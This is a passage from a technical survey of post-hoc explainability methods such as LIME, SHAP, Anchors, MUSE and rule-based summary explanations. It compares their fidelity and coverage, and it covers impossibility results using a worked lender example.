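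A large model has too many groups of features to average over them all. Lundberg and Lee's model-agnostic version, Kernel SHAP, samples groups and fits a weighted sum to the results, much as LIME does but with weights derived from the conditions above, so it has most of LIME's difficulties. Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as an average over cases that share the applicant's values in *S*, but to make the calculation practical they allow an approximation in which the other features vary independently, which again produces impossible clients. Kernel SHAP was the steadier of the two explainers in Patel's experiment, with a typical correlation of 0.997 between repeated rankings. Its attributions also added up almost perfectly in all 3,240 explanations, but Patel points out that the method guarantees this by construction, so the sum doesn't show how stable the attributions are.

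### Tests against known answers

Researchers can find out how often explainers misattribute by building models whose correct explanation they know in advance. In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) randomly generated 2,000 formulas. Each formula was a sum of terms that each used one feature or several interacting ones, so they could calculate exactly what every term contributed to an output. They let LIME, Kernel SHAP and three other explainers query the formulas and compared the explanations with the true contributions.

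Errors grew for all five explainers as formulas had more features, more interactions, or more features per interaction. SHAP did best. Some explainers often returned no explanation. SHAP explained 91% of the formulas, while LIME explained only 39%. LIME sometimes failed because it altered inputs to values for which the formula was undefined. It also seemed to improve on formulas with many features only because it returned no explanations for the harder ones.

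Carmichael and Scheirer repeated the test with models trained on real data. Some were generalized additive models, which add up smooth curves, and others were neural networks with the same additive structure. The error below is the cosine distance between the explanation and the truth. It is 0 when the two give the features the same relative contributions, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are opposite.

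| Data | Model | LIME error | SHAP error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | additive curves | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | additive curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO (home-equity credit) | additive curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO (home-equity credit) | neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
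| MNIST (handwritten digits) | neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

On the credit data, LIME's estimates of the additive curves were almost unrelated to the actual curves. Such an error could matter to an auditor. In the Boston data, for example, the neural network predicted house prices using a feature derived from the proportion of Black residents in a town. SHAP traced this feature's effect fairly closely, but LIME captured only its average contribution, and another explainer, MAPLE, missed the effect entirely. The study also found that a surrogate with accurate predictions can still attribute them to the wrong features, as the lender's surrogate does.

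In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023), Carmichael and Scheirer answered the question in their title with a nuanced "no". The paper uses the same 2,000 formulas and the same results on real data, so it should not count as independent confirmation. The "no" also seems harsh on SHAP, given the last column of the table. But the test is lenient toward SHAP when features interact, because it adds up the explainer's numbers for all of them and compares only the total with the truth. The lender's rule is a single interaction of income, history and guarantor. SHAP's total for the three is correct, so it would get a perfect score, and so would an explainer that gave the entire 0.625 to the guarantor. Carmichael and Scheirer recognized this problem and added a separate measure of how closely the explainer's features match the model's terms, but the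 errors in the table don't include it. They argue that an explainer that does poorly on additive models should not be expected to do well on ordinary neural networks, which contain more interactions.

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, trained neural networks on three artificial tasks with 20 features each and compared explainers' rankings of the features with the true rankings. LIME's average correlation with the true rankings was 0.696 on a task built from weighted sums, 0.358 on one with curved effects and only five relevant features, and 0.230 on one built mainly from products of features. The version of SHAP tested is specific to neural networks, so it is not model-agnostic. Its correlation fell less, from 0.642 to 0.511 and then 0.466. Katakam was also introducing a rival method, which had the highest correlation on all three tasks.

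These numbers may also understate the explainers' fidelity, because Katakam took the true ranking from the formula that generated the data, whereas the explainers were describing a network trained on that data. The networks fitted their training examples perfectly, including the random noise, so they may have used some of the irrelevant features. An explainer that correctly reported this would score lower. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) shows that this can happen. Its data had three informative features and seven redundant ones. When there was little noise, LIME's top three features agreed much better with the features the model relied on than with the three informative ones. The model was relying on redundant features, so LIME was sound, by the definition used here, in ranking them highly.

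Low scores on tests of this kind therefore reflect both the explainer's errors and the model's. Carmichael and Scheirer avoid this problem by taking the ground truth from the model itself. In Katakam's test, the networks' errors are still unlikely to be the only cause of the steep fall in LIME's scores. LIME did much worse on the third task than on the second, although the networks were about equally accurate on both, at 85% on the second and 84% on the third.

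### What defenders of surrogates reply

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed estimating how well each LIME surrogate fits and showing users that estimate with the explanation. They did not claim that LIME would always be faithful. An approximation can be useful if its readers know how rough it is. The rule "approve if income is high" describes the lender's decisions poorly, but someone who knows how often it fails can use it as a rough guide.

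The stated error has to be reliable, though, and the perfect score on six applicants was not. Shrotri and colleagues developed a way to estimate the agreement between surrogate and model with a guarantee attached:

Pr[ (1 − *ε*)*ρ* ≤ *ρ̂* ≤ (1 + *ε*)*ρ* ] ≥ 1 − *δ*

Pr is probability, *ρ* is the true share of inputs in a chosen region on which the surrogate and the model give the same label, and *ρ̂* is the estimate of *ρ*. The user sets the tolerance *ε* and the acceptable risk *δ* that the estimate falls outside it, and the procedure calculates the number of queries needed. For the one-question tree, *ρ* is 10/16, or 0.625. With *ε* at 0.1 and *δ* at 0.05, the estimate would fall between 0.56 and 0.69 at least 95% of the time. If agreement is clearly too low, the procedure stops early and reports a failure.

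Users of this method can also choose the region, which often does more good than a better surrogate. Among applicants with a clean history, "approve if income is high" is right for six out of eight. Among those with a clean history and no guarantor, it is right for all four. A bad explanation of the whole lender is thus a perfect one for part of it, provided that the explanation states which part. (Explainers that produce rules build this condition into the explanation itself.)

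The guarantee covers only agreement on labels, which is what *ρ* measures. The weighted sum with a cut just above 0.5 would get a perfect *ρ* score, but its weights would still mislead readers about how much a guarantor counts in the model. Stating the surrogate's error answers the objection that surrogates are approximate, but it doesn't help readers who assume the surrogate works the same way as the model.

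Sokol and Flach defend post-hoc explainers differently, describing them as sets of interchangeable parts and arguing that a faithful explainer needs parts chosen for the case at hand. On this view, many poor results reflect default settings rather than a flaw in the whole approach. The lender example supports them. If the explainer queries all sixteen applicants and fits a decision tree instead of a weighted sum, it can find a tree that splits on history, then income, then guarantor. That tree is right about every applicant and shows that a guarantor matters only when income is low. Patel's experiment found a more modest improvement when LIME sorted continuous features such as age into ranges before fitting, with the median variance explained rising from 54.5% to about 62%.

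It is hard to know which parts to choose. A tree suits the lender's rule because the rule consists of yes-or-no conditions, but someone who can only query the model doesn't know that beforehand. Carmichael and Scheirer warn that people may adjust the settings until an explanation looks right, which favors plausible explanations. Published research gives limited help. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of modified versions of LIME, found no agreed standard for evaluating them. About half of the papers came without code, and many compared their version only with the original LIME, so it is often unclear which of two improved versions is better.

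## Trading soundness against completeness when an explanation must be short

Soundness and completeness conflict only when an explanation has to be short, because otherwise the lender could print its whole model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, name three quantities that matter when people use an explanation to predict a model's behavior: how often they think they can predict it (coverage), how often they are right when they think so (precision), and how much effort it takes. When effort is limited, raising precision usually lowers coverage.

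This trade-off is easy to measure when the explanation is a rule. A rule's precision is the share of the cases it applies to where its prediction matches the model's, and its coverage is the share of all cases it applies to. Suppose applicant 1111 asks why the lender approved their application. Each rule below predicts approval for anyone who meets its conditions, and the scores are calculated over all sixteen applicants.

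| Rule | Conditions | Precision | Coverage | Approvals found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 6/16 | 16/16 | 6 of 6 |
| Clean history | 1 | 6/8 | 8/16 | 6 of 6 |
| Clean history and high income | 2 | 4/4 | 4/16 | 4 of 6 |
| Clean history and high income, or clean history and a guarantor | 4 | 6/6 | 6/16 | 6 of 6 |
| The same four facts as applicant 1111 | 4 | 1/1 | 1/16 | 1 of 6 |

With only two conditions, the lender has to choose between soundness and completeness. "Clean history" covers all six approvals but wrongly includes 0100 and 0110. Adding high income removes both errors but loses 0101 and 0111, who got their loans through guarantors. With four conditions, the lender can combine the two sound rules, which together cover every approval without error. The trade-off therefore comes from the limit on length, though the last row shows that extra length can also add nothing.

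Counting conditions is a crude way to measure effort. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as the mental effort an explanation demands, but they found that the formulas in use essentially measure size. For example, "A clean history, plus a high income or a guarantor" describes the same six approvals in three conditions, but the reader also has to work through an "or".

Some decisions also need much shorter explanations than others. For applicant 0011, the rule "poor history means refusal" has a single condition, with a precision of 8/8 and a coverage of 8/16. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about models that use many features. If a missing credit history outweighs everything else in an application for a large loan, that one factor faithfully explains the refusal, however many features the model uses.

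### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, turned the choice between precision and coverage into a setting. The user fixes a minimum precision *τ*, and the explainer looks for the widest rule that reaches it:

maximise cov(*A*) subject to Pr[ prec(*A*) ≥ *τ* ] ≥ 1 − *δ*

*A* is a rule made of the applicant's own feature values. Like LIME, the explainer queries the model on altered copies of the input. The rule's coverage, cov(*A*), is the share of these copies that meet the rule. Its precision, prec(*A*), is the share of the copies meeting the rule that get the same output as the applicant. *δ* is the risk the user accepts that the rule's precision is below *τ*. Ribeiro and colleagues set *τ* to 0.95 and *δ* to 0.05, and they call a rule an anchor if it meets this requirement.

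For applicant 1111, with altered inputs drawn evenly from the sixteen applicants, the search runs as follows:

1. It starts from the empty rule, which has a precision of 0.375.
2. It tries each condition alone. Clean history reaches 0.75, high income and the guarantor 0.5 each, and home ownership 0.375, so none of them passes.
3. It extends the most promising rules by one condition. Clean history with high income reaches 1, and so does clean history with a guarantor, while clean history with a home stays at 0.75.
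4. It returns the widest rule that passes. Two rules tie at 4/16, so the applicant sees one of them and never hears of the other.

If *τ* had been 0.7, "clean history" would have passed in the second step, and the user would have accepted the errors on 0100 and 0110 in exchange for twice the coverage.

The explainer can only estimate precision on a real model. It keeps ten candidate rules in each round and uses its queries on the ones that are hardest to tell apart, a technique developed for finding the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. It then keeps querying a leading rule until it can determine with confidence whether the rule's precision is above or below *τ*. Each explanation in the paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

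The guarantee covers the altered inputs, not future applicants. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues hold the features in the rule fixed and copy the rest of the row from a real record. Suppose 96% of the people in the lender's records have a high income or a guarantor. "Clean history" then has a precision of 0.96 and passes, even though the lender refuses two of the eight possible applicants the rule covers. If more people with neither apply next year, the rule's precision will fall even if the model stays the same.

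In the original experiments, simulated users applied each explanation to cases they had not seen. The figures below are for models that add up the outputs of 400 small decision trees.

| Data | Precision, Anchors | Precision, LIME applied to every case | Coverage, Anchors | Coverage, LIME tuned to the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Reoffending | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
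| Lending | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |

LIME could match the precision of Anchors only because the researchers tuned a cutoff on the test cases themselves, which no real user could do. Even with that help, it covered more cases on one dataset and fewer on the other two. (The reoffending figure is slightly under the 95% threshold, which can happen when researchers check rules on one set of records and score them on another.)

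High precision greatly reduced coverage. The average anchor for the reoffending model applied to fewer than one person in twenty. When the researchers chose ten anchors to cover as many people as possible, they together covered about half. As with the lender, regaining completeness without losing soundness required more rules.

This is less practical when the input is close to the model's decision boundary. For one man, whom the income model placed in the higher bracket with a probability of only 0.57, the anchor needed nine of his twelve features. It was precise, but it was barely shorter than the full list and applied to hardly anyone else. The Alan Turing Institute warns that the search may find no suitable rule if the precision requirement is too strict. A rule that repeats every feature value always meets the requirement, but it is too long and specific to be suitable.

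### Rules that hold for every past case

A threshold of 95% still lets one case in twenty meet every condition and get the opposite answer. A high average will not satisfy a refused applicant who meets someone approved under the same conditions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, report that model-agnostic explanations fitted cases with opposite predictions up to 99.7% of the time on some datasets and models.

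Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, exclude this for every case on record. Their rule must apply to the person who asked, and the model must have made the same prediction for everyone in the dataset who meets its conditions. Among the rules that pass, up to a maximum length, they look for the best score:

maximise *wₛ* × support − *w𝒸* × conditions

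Support is the number of people in the dataset who meet the rule. With *wₛ* at 1 and *w𝒸* at 10, a rule with one fewer condition can cover up to ten fewer people and still score at least as well. The rule must be sound on the data, so the only trade-off is between completeness and length.

Rudin and Shaposhnik use the term "summary-explanation" for an explanation that summarises a model's predictions and makes no claim about how the model reached them. For example, the statement "the model predicted default for all 500 people with a credit history of under five years" can be true even if the model does not use the length of anyone's credit history.

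In an earlier version of the paper, Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019) tested the method on 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, with several kinds of model. The rules had 2.14 conditions on average and an average support of 1,020 people, although a tenth of them had a support of 29 or less. When the researchers converted the data to yes-or-no features and allowed longer rules, an average of one more condition per rule raised the average support by about 300 people. A higher limit on length lets the search replace a narrow condition with several broad ones, which can increase support even though adding a condition to an existing rule cannot.

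A rule that agrees with every record in a sample can still be wrong for other cases. On the six-applicant sample, the shortest consistent rule for applicant 1111 is the one-question tree's "high income means approval", which is right for only half of all high-income applicants. Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, tested rules on census data by searching all combinations of feature values for exceptions. They found at least one exception to 97.4% of the rules from Rudin and Shaposhnik's shortest-rule algorithm and to about 87.0% of anchors.

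Those percentages are a little unfair to both methods. Anchors does not guarantee 100% precision, and some of the combinations may describe people who could not exist. The consistent rule is also still true of past applicants, though it is false if someone reads it as a guarantee about the next applicant.

*Explaining with Greater Support* (Peng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) relaxes the requirement instead. Its method maximises support among rules that have at most four conditions and hold for at least a share *q* of the people they cover. If the lender's records contained each of the sixteen applicants once, the best rule for 1111 would have a support of 4 with *q* at 1, 8 with *q* at 0.75, and 16 with *q* at 0.375. Someone who runs the method at several values of *q* can see how much coverage they would gain by lowering it before deciding whether to do so. *q* works much like *τ* in Anchors,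 except that Peng and colleagues count existing records, so they do not need to query the model.

However, the calculation is slow. Even for strictly consistent rules, a standard solver averaged 101 seconds with 1,000 records and 1,852 seconds with 10,000. The relaxed problem is harder, and Peng and colleagues solve it approximately by considering only a sample of the features at a time.

### A few rules for a whole model

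A single rule explains the decision about one applicant, but an auditor or a doctor may want an explanation of the entire model that fits on a page. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method called BETA for this purpose. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) described the approach more fully under the name MUSE.

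Both produce rules on two levels. The outer conditions pick out a group of cases, and the inner rules give the model's decisions within it. For the lender, an outer condition might be "clean history", with two inner rules under it: approve if the income is high, and approve if there is a guarantor. Leaving out constants, the method searches for the set of rules with the highest value of

*λ*₁ × cover − *λ*₂ × disagreement − *λ*₃ × rule overlap − *λ*₄ × feature overlap − *λ*₅ × conditions

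The terms have the following meanings:

- **Cover** is the number of cases that meet at least one rule.
- **Disagreement** counts the cases in which a rule gives a different answer from the model.
- **Rule overlap** counts cases that meet more than one rule, since these leave the reader with two reasons for one decision.
- **Feature overlap** counts features that appear in both an outer condition and an inner rule.
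- **Conditions** is the total number of conditions in all the rules.

MUSE also sets hard limits, which in its experiments were 20 rules, 7 conditions in any one outer or inner part, and 5 groups.

The weights *λ* determine how the method trades soundness against completeness. Two possible explanations of the lender's approvals each consist of one rule. With every weight at 1, "clean history" scores 8 − 2 − 1 = 5, and "clean history and high income" scores 4 − 0 − 2 = 2. If the weight on disagreement rises to 3, "clean history" drops to 1, and the sound rule, still at 2, scores higher. Few users could say in advance whether an error should count as much as one covered case or three. In MUSE, the researchers tuned the weights to meet targets that are easier to understand: rules that cover at least 95% of cases, no more than 5% of cases covered by several rules, and, apparently, at least 85%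 agreement with the model.

Finding the best set of rules is too slow in general, so the method uses a local search that guarantees about a fifth of the highest possible score. This guarantee means little because the full formula includes large constants that keep each term from going negative. With equal weights, an explanation with no rules at all would already score more than a fifth of the maximum, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

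In the main experiment, the researchers explained a neural network trained to diagnose depression from the records of about 33,000 people. With an average of ten conditions per rule, BETA agreed with the network on about 85% of cases, while the rival methods needed at least twenty conditions to do as well. The MUSE paper gives about 80% for what seems to be the same experiment. The rules covered between 95% and 98% of people, and only 1% to 2% fell under more than one rule. Although BETA needed fewer conditions than its rivals, ten is still a lot to read for an explanation that disagrees with the network on about one patient in six or seven.

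The researchers also asked 33 people questions about the network's behaviour, such as whether it would certainly classify a 65-year-old woman as healthy. People with BETA's rules answered 94.5% correctly, compared with 89.2% and 83.7% for two other kinds of rule set, and they were faster. When 11 further participants got rules grouped by the features in the question, such as smoking and exercise, accuracy rose to 98.3% and the average time fell from 160 seconds to 78. But Lakkaraju and colleagues marked the answers against the rules rather than the network, so a participant with a perfect score would still be wrong about the network wherever the rules described it incorrectly.

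*How do I fool you?* (2019) extends MUSE to build deliberately misleading explanations, which favour features that users consider relevant and leave out those they would object to. Where features are correlated, such an explanation can agree with the model on every case while using none of the model's features. For example, if everyone with a clean credit history in the lender's records owned a home and nobody else did, rules about home ownership could replace rules about credit history without changing any prediction for those records.

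### Stating where an explanation applies

Restricting the one-question tree to some of the lender's applicants made it exact, and the same restriction can help when an explanation must be short. "The lender approves people with a clean history and refuses everyone else" is right for fourteen of the sixteen applicants, including all eight who have a guarantor. The lender can therefore write, "If you have a guarantor, we decide on your credit history alone." This adds a condition and covers only half of the applicants, but it removes every error. It also covers twice as many people as "a clean history and a guarantor mean approval", because it explains refusals too.

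A writer short of space will be tempted to cut the extra condition, especially since the person reading the letter has a guarantor anyway. Without it, the sentence is false for 0100 and 0110, and readers can't tell where it stops being true. LIME's explanations have this weakness because they don't show readers the neighbourhood they apply to.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested how much this matters with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students saw an explanation of one prediction, then predicted the model's output for new cases or answered "I don't know". On the income data, students given a LIME explanation answered 89.2% of the time and were right in 68.3% of their answers, while those given an anchor answered only 43.1% of the time but were always right. Out of 100 cases, that is roughly 61 right and 28 wrong with LIME, and 43 right and none wrong with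 the anchor. A developer who can check each guess might prefer the LIME explanation, but an applicant deciding whether to change jobs before reapplying should prefer the anchor.

The study's other results were mixed. On the reoffending data, about 98% of students' answers were correct with either explanation, but students with LIME answered more than twice as often. On the income data, LIME had slightly higher precision after a second explanation (89.9% against 87.4%). With a model that answers questions about pictures, anchors did far better, and on one of the two pictures students with LIME did worse than students with no explanation. The study had few participants, so the safest conclusion is that stating where an explanation applies often prevents confident mistakes but makes people answer "I don't know" more often.

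An explanation can let the reader choose the size of the region. In *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues arrange explanations in a tree that runs from single cases through groups to the whole dataset. A tree for the lender could have "credit history decides" at the top, which is right for fourteen of the sixteen applicants. The next level down would divide applicants by whether they have a guarantor. Credit history alone decides for applicants with a guarantor, while those without one need both a clean history and a high income. Each of these lower-level statements is right for all eight applicants it covers.

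A stated region protects readers only if they can tell whether they are in it. Applicants know whether they have a guarantor, but they can't be expected to know whether they are within a certain weighted distance of applicant 1111, even if the letter gives the formula.

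## What has been proved impossible

More queries or better settings would reduce many of the errors described so far, but researchers have proved that several others remain no matter how well someone builds the explainer. Each proof rests on assumptions about the model and its inputs, so a result that holds for a neural network may not hold for the lender's model.

### Explanations that contradict each other

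In the sample of six applicants that produced the one-question tree, the lender approves everyone with a high income and refuses everyone with a poor history. An explainer working from that sample could give "high income" as the reason for approving 1100 and "poor history" as the reason for refusing 0000. Applicant 1000, who is not in the sample, has both a high income and a poor history, so the two explanations predict opposite decisions. The lender refuses 1000, so the income explanation is false, but nobody could discover that from the six cases.

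Amgoud and colleagues call an explainer coherent if this cannot happen. For any two cases *x* and *x′* in the sample, with explanations *E* and *E′*, coherence requires that

if *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x′*), then *E* ∪ *E′* is contradictory

where *f* is the model and a set of feature values is contradictory if it gives one feature two different values. "High income" and "low income" contradict each other, so no applicant can fit both. "High income" and "poor history" do not.

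The six applicants are enough to prove that an explainer that is exhaustive on the sample cannot be coherent, because it has to return every explanation that fits the sample, including "high income" for 1100 and "poor history" for 0000.

The other limit concerns explainers that return only some of the valid explanations. Amgoud and colleagues proved that no explainer can guarantee all of the following for every model and sample:

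- Each explanation consists of the applicant's own feature values.
- Every applicant in the sample gets at least one explanation.
- No explanation has a redundant part, meaning a value that the explainer could drop without letting in a sampled case with a different outcome.
- The explanations are coherent.

The six-applicant sample does not prove this, because an explainer could explain every decision by income alone. "High income" for the approvals and "low income" for the refusals are short, fit all six cases and never clash. Other samples offer no such way out. Suppose the explainer sees only these four applicants:

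| Applicant | Income | History | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | high | clean | no | approved |
| 0101 | low | clean | yes | approved |
| 0100 | low | clean | no | refused |
| 0001 | low | poor | yes | refused |

Applicants 1100 and 0100 differ only in income. An explanation of 1100's approval that left out income would also fit 0100, so it would conflict with whatever reason the explainer gave for refusing 0100. Neither refused applicant has a high income, so "high income" is enough by itself and adding anything to it would be redundant. It is therefore the only explanation the explainer can give for 1100. By the same reasoning, "poor history" is the only one it can give for 0001, who differs from the approved applicant 0101 only in history. The explainer has to give "high income" as a reason for approval and "poor history" as a reason for refusal, but applicant 1000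 fits both. The published proof applies the same idea to three cases with three different outcomes.

New data can also overturn explanations of this kind. If applicant 1000 joins the four in the sample, "high income" no longer fits the sample, and the explainer has to replace it with a longer explanation of applicant 1100 that it would previously have rejected as redundant.

A contradiction does little harm if no real case could trigger it. Amgoud and colleagues use a dataset of 101 zoo animals, in which "gives milk" is enough to identify the antelope as a mammal and "has feathers" is enough to identify the crow as a bird. These explanations are incoherent by the definition, although no animal in the data has both features. They suggest that rules about which inputs are possible might remove such conflicts. Such rules would not help the lender, because an applicant can be well paid and have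 a poor credit history.

Amgoud and colleagues would rather accept redundant parts than contradictions or missing explanations, because the law entitles people to an explanation and an explanation should not be wrong. They describe three coherent explainers. The simplest repeats all the applicant's feature values, which is useless. The second, called irrefutable, keeps an explanation only if it doesn't contradict any other explanation that fits the sample. On the original six applicants, its shortest explanation for 1111 is "high income, clean history and a guarantor", and for 1100, "high income, clean history and no home". Both are true of the lender, but the second could persuade someone that owning a home counts against them. For the antelope, the irrefutable explanation in the paper needs 14 of the 16 features.

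The third explainer fits a surrogate, such as a decision tree, that agrees with the model on the whole sample, and then explains the surrogate. Its explanations are much shorter: "gives milk" for the antelope, and "has feathers and gives no milk" for the crow. For the six applicants, the one-question tree would qualify as the surrogate. The resulting explanations are coherent but wrong about six of the sixteen possible applicants. Irrefutable explanations can also be false outside the sample. Coherence prevents an explainer from contradicting itself, which is much weaker than soundness. Amgoud and colleagues leave open whether a fast, coherent explainer could recover most of the explanations that hold for every possible input.

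### Explanations that rule nothing out

A true explanation can still be worthless if it excludes nothing that its reader thought possible. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this idea into a test. Let *F* be the set of models that the reader considers possible. Once the reader knows the prediction for an input *x*₀, only the models that make this prediction remain, and these form the set *F*_predict. The models that would also receive the same explanation form a smaller or equal set, *F*_explain. The explanation is informative if, for a random batch *S* of inputs,

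Pr[ *F*_explain restricted to *S* ⊊ *F*_predict restricted to *S* ] > 0

Restricting a set of models to *S* means listing every pattern of outputs they could produce on that batch, and ⊊ means the first list is strictly shorter. An informative explanation therefore has some chance of excluding a pattern that was possible before. The explanation "You were refused because the model refused you" is sound but not informative.

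In the lender example, someone who knows only that the model uses four yes-or-no features has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible models to consider. Learning that the lender approves 1111 leaves 32,768. Also learning that it would refuse the same applicant with a poor history (1011) leaves 16,384. The rule "a clean history and a high income mean approval" determines the decision for four of the 16 possible inputs, so by itself it leaves 4,096.

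The counterfactual about 1011 is informative because a random batch may well include 1011. If features vary continuously, as income does when the lender records the exact amount, a random batch has no chance of including the input that the counterfactual describes. On all other inputs, a model from a broad enough class can still give any output. Günther and colleagues use these two facts to prove that an ordinary counterfactual, meaning any input with a different outcome, is uninformative if the model could be any continuous function or a decision tree of any depth.

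The proof for gradients is similar. A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes, measured at *x*₀. For any model that makes the right prediction at *x*₀ and any finite batch of other inputs, a small gap almost certainly separates *x*₀ from the nearest member of the batch. Changing the function only inside that gap can give it the reported gradient without altering any output on the batch. The explanation therefore doesn't rule out any pattern of outputs on the batch. For example, adding tiny ripples to a straight line can give it any gradient at *x*₀ while hardly changing its outputs.

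Each negative result has a positive counterpart for a narrower class of models:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | the gradient is bounded and changes no faster than a fixed rate |
| Ordinary counterfactual | any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | the tree has limited depth, or the score changes no faster than a fixed rate and the explanation includes the counterfactual's score |
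| SHAP values | a tree of any depth | the tree has limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a tree of any depth | the tree has limited depth |

If there is a limit on how fast the score can change, a single counterfactual shows the outcome for a whole region around it. Suppose a negative score means refusal, the counterfactual scores −0.4, and the score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. Every input less than 0.2 away from the counterfactual must then also have a negative score. Two kinds of explanation show the outcome for a region without such a limit. An anchor with perfect precision shows the outcome for every input it covers, and the closest possible counterfactual shows that every input nearer to *x*₀ than the counterfactual is has the same outcome as *x*₀. But most software finds counterfactuals by a rough search, which doesn't guarantee that the result is the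 closest.

The result for SHAP also covers additive models, which add up one curve per feature, if each curve can be a tree of any depth. This is compatible with Carmichael and Scheirer's finding that SHAP is almost exact on additive models. SHAP correctly reports how much the applicant's actual income contributes compared with the average, but if the income curve could jump anywhere, that number gives no information about what an income one dollar higher would contribute.

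"Uninformative" is too strong a word for some of these cases. Someone who knows that an anchor has a precision of 95% can be 95% confident about the next random case that meets its conditions. But they cannot rule out any pattern of outcomes for a particular batch, because every case in it might be an exception. Günther and colleagues count only what a reader can exclude with certainty, and they leave conclusions based on probability to future work. By their standard, if one of these explanations is uninformative, so is any finite number of them (for anchors, provided that they do not overlap).

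Günther and colleagues' definition can also be very lenient. A tree of depth 20 can have more than a million leaves, yet it meets the condition of limited depth, and an explanation counts as informative if it excludes even one pattern. They therefore treat informativeness as a minimum requirement. They advise telling readers something about how complex or stable the model is, because otherwise readers have no grounds for applying an explanation to any other case.

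### Attributions that add up

People usually read a feature attribution to find out what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that many attributions cannot be used for this. The theorem covers every method that satisfies both efficiency, called completeness in the paper, and linearity. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

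Suppose three lenders score applications only by the size of the loan. An applicant asks for $50,000. The baseline is a set of past applicants, half of whom asked for $20,000 and half for $80,000.

| Loan requested | $20,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A's score | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Lender B's score | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Lender C's score | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

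The applicant scores 0.6 with all three lenders and the baseline average is 0.4, so any efficient method gives loan size an attribution of +0.2. But the applicant should ask for slightly more from lender A and slightly less from lender B, while a small change makes no difference to lender C. The attribution is correct for all three lenders but doesn't help the applicant decide what to do.

The general proof uses the same method. It starts with any behaviour near the applicant's value, then adjusts the model further away until the baseline average produces any desired attribution. Linearity ensures that this works for one feature at a time in a model with many. The proof requires a feature that can take more than a few values, a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood, and a class of models flexible enough to contain the adjusted one. Neural networks of reasonable size are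 flexible enough. The theorem does not cover the lender with sixteen applicants because its features are only yes or no, but its attributions have a similar weakness, since applicant 1111 gets a positive attribution for a guarantor whom the lender does not require.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on any test that relies on the attribution alone. Suppose the test has to decide whether raising a feature would raise the output. Its specificity is its lowest chance of being right about any model where raising the feature would help, and its sensitivity is its lowest chance of being right about any model where it would not. Then

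specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss does equally well, since it gives 0.5 for both. A positive attribution doesn't show that increasing the feature would increase the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant. People do draw the second conclusion. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure.

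The theorem concerns the worst case, so it leaves open whether attributions are more reliable for models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a proof about simple curves and an experiment. For the family *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn at random, they prove that under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of the attribution at *x* = 1 disagrees with the direction of the curve more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of moving a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test.

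Gradients and a narrowly focused version of LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, though no method did well on the three image datasets. The tabular results reverse the ranking in Carmichael and Scheirer's tests, where SHAP easily beat LIME, because the two studies asked different questions. Carmichael and Scheirer asked how much each feature contributes compared with an average, which is what SHAP measures, while Bilodeau and colleagues asked how the model behaves near a given input, which is closer to what a gradient measures.

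Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that a gradient does answer that question if the change is small enough. But as Günther and colleagues point out, a reader who doesn't know how quickly the gradient can vary doesn't know how small the change must be.

The alternative is to skip the attribution and query the model. An applicant who wants to know whether to ask for more can have lender B score a request for $55,000. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries it takes to find out whether a feature matters at all near a given input. If the output can change by at most *L* per unit, then *n* random queries never raise a false alarm, and they detect a real effect with a probability of

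1 − (1 − 2*ε* / (*Lδ*))ⁿ

where *δ* is the range searched and *ε* is the smallest effect that counts. With *L* at 1, *δ* at 0.05 and *ε* at 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance. The cost rises steeply when several features may change together, and a search over ten features takes about 20,000 queries. The limit on *L* is another assumption about the model, but attributions would fail even with it.

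### How long a fully faithful explanation must be

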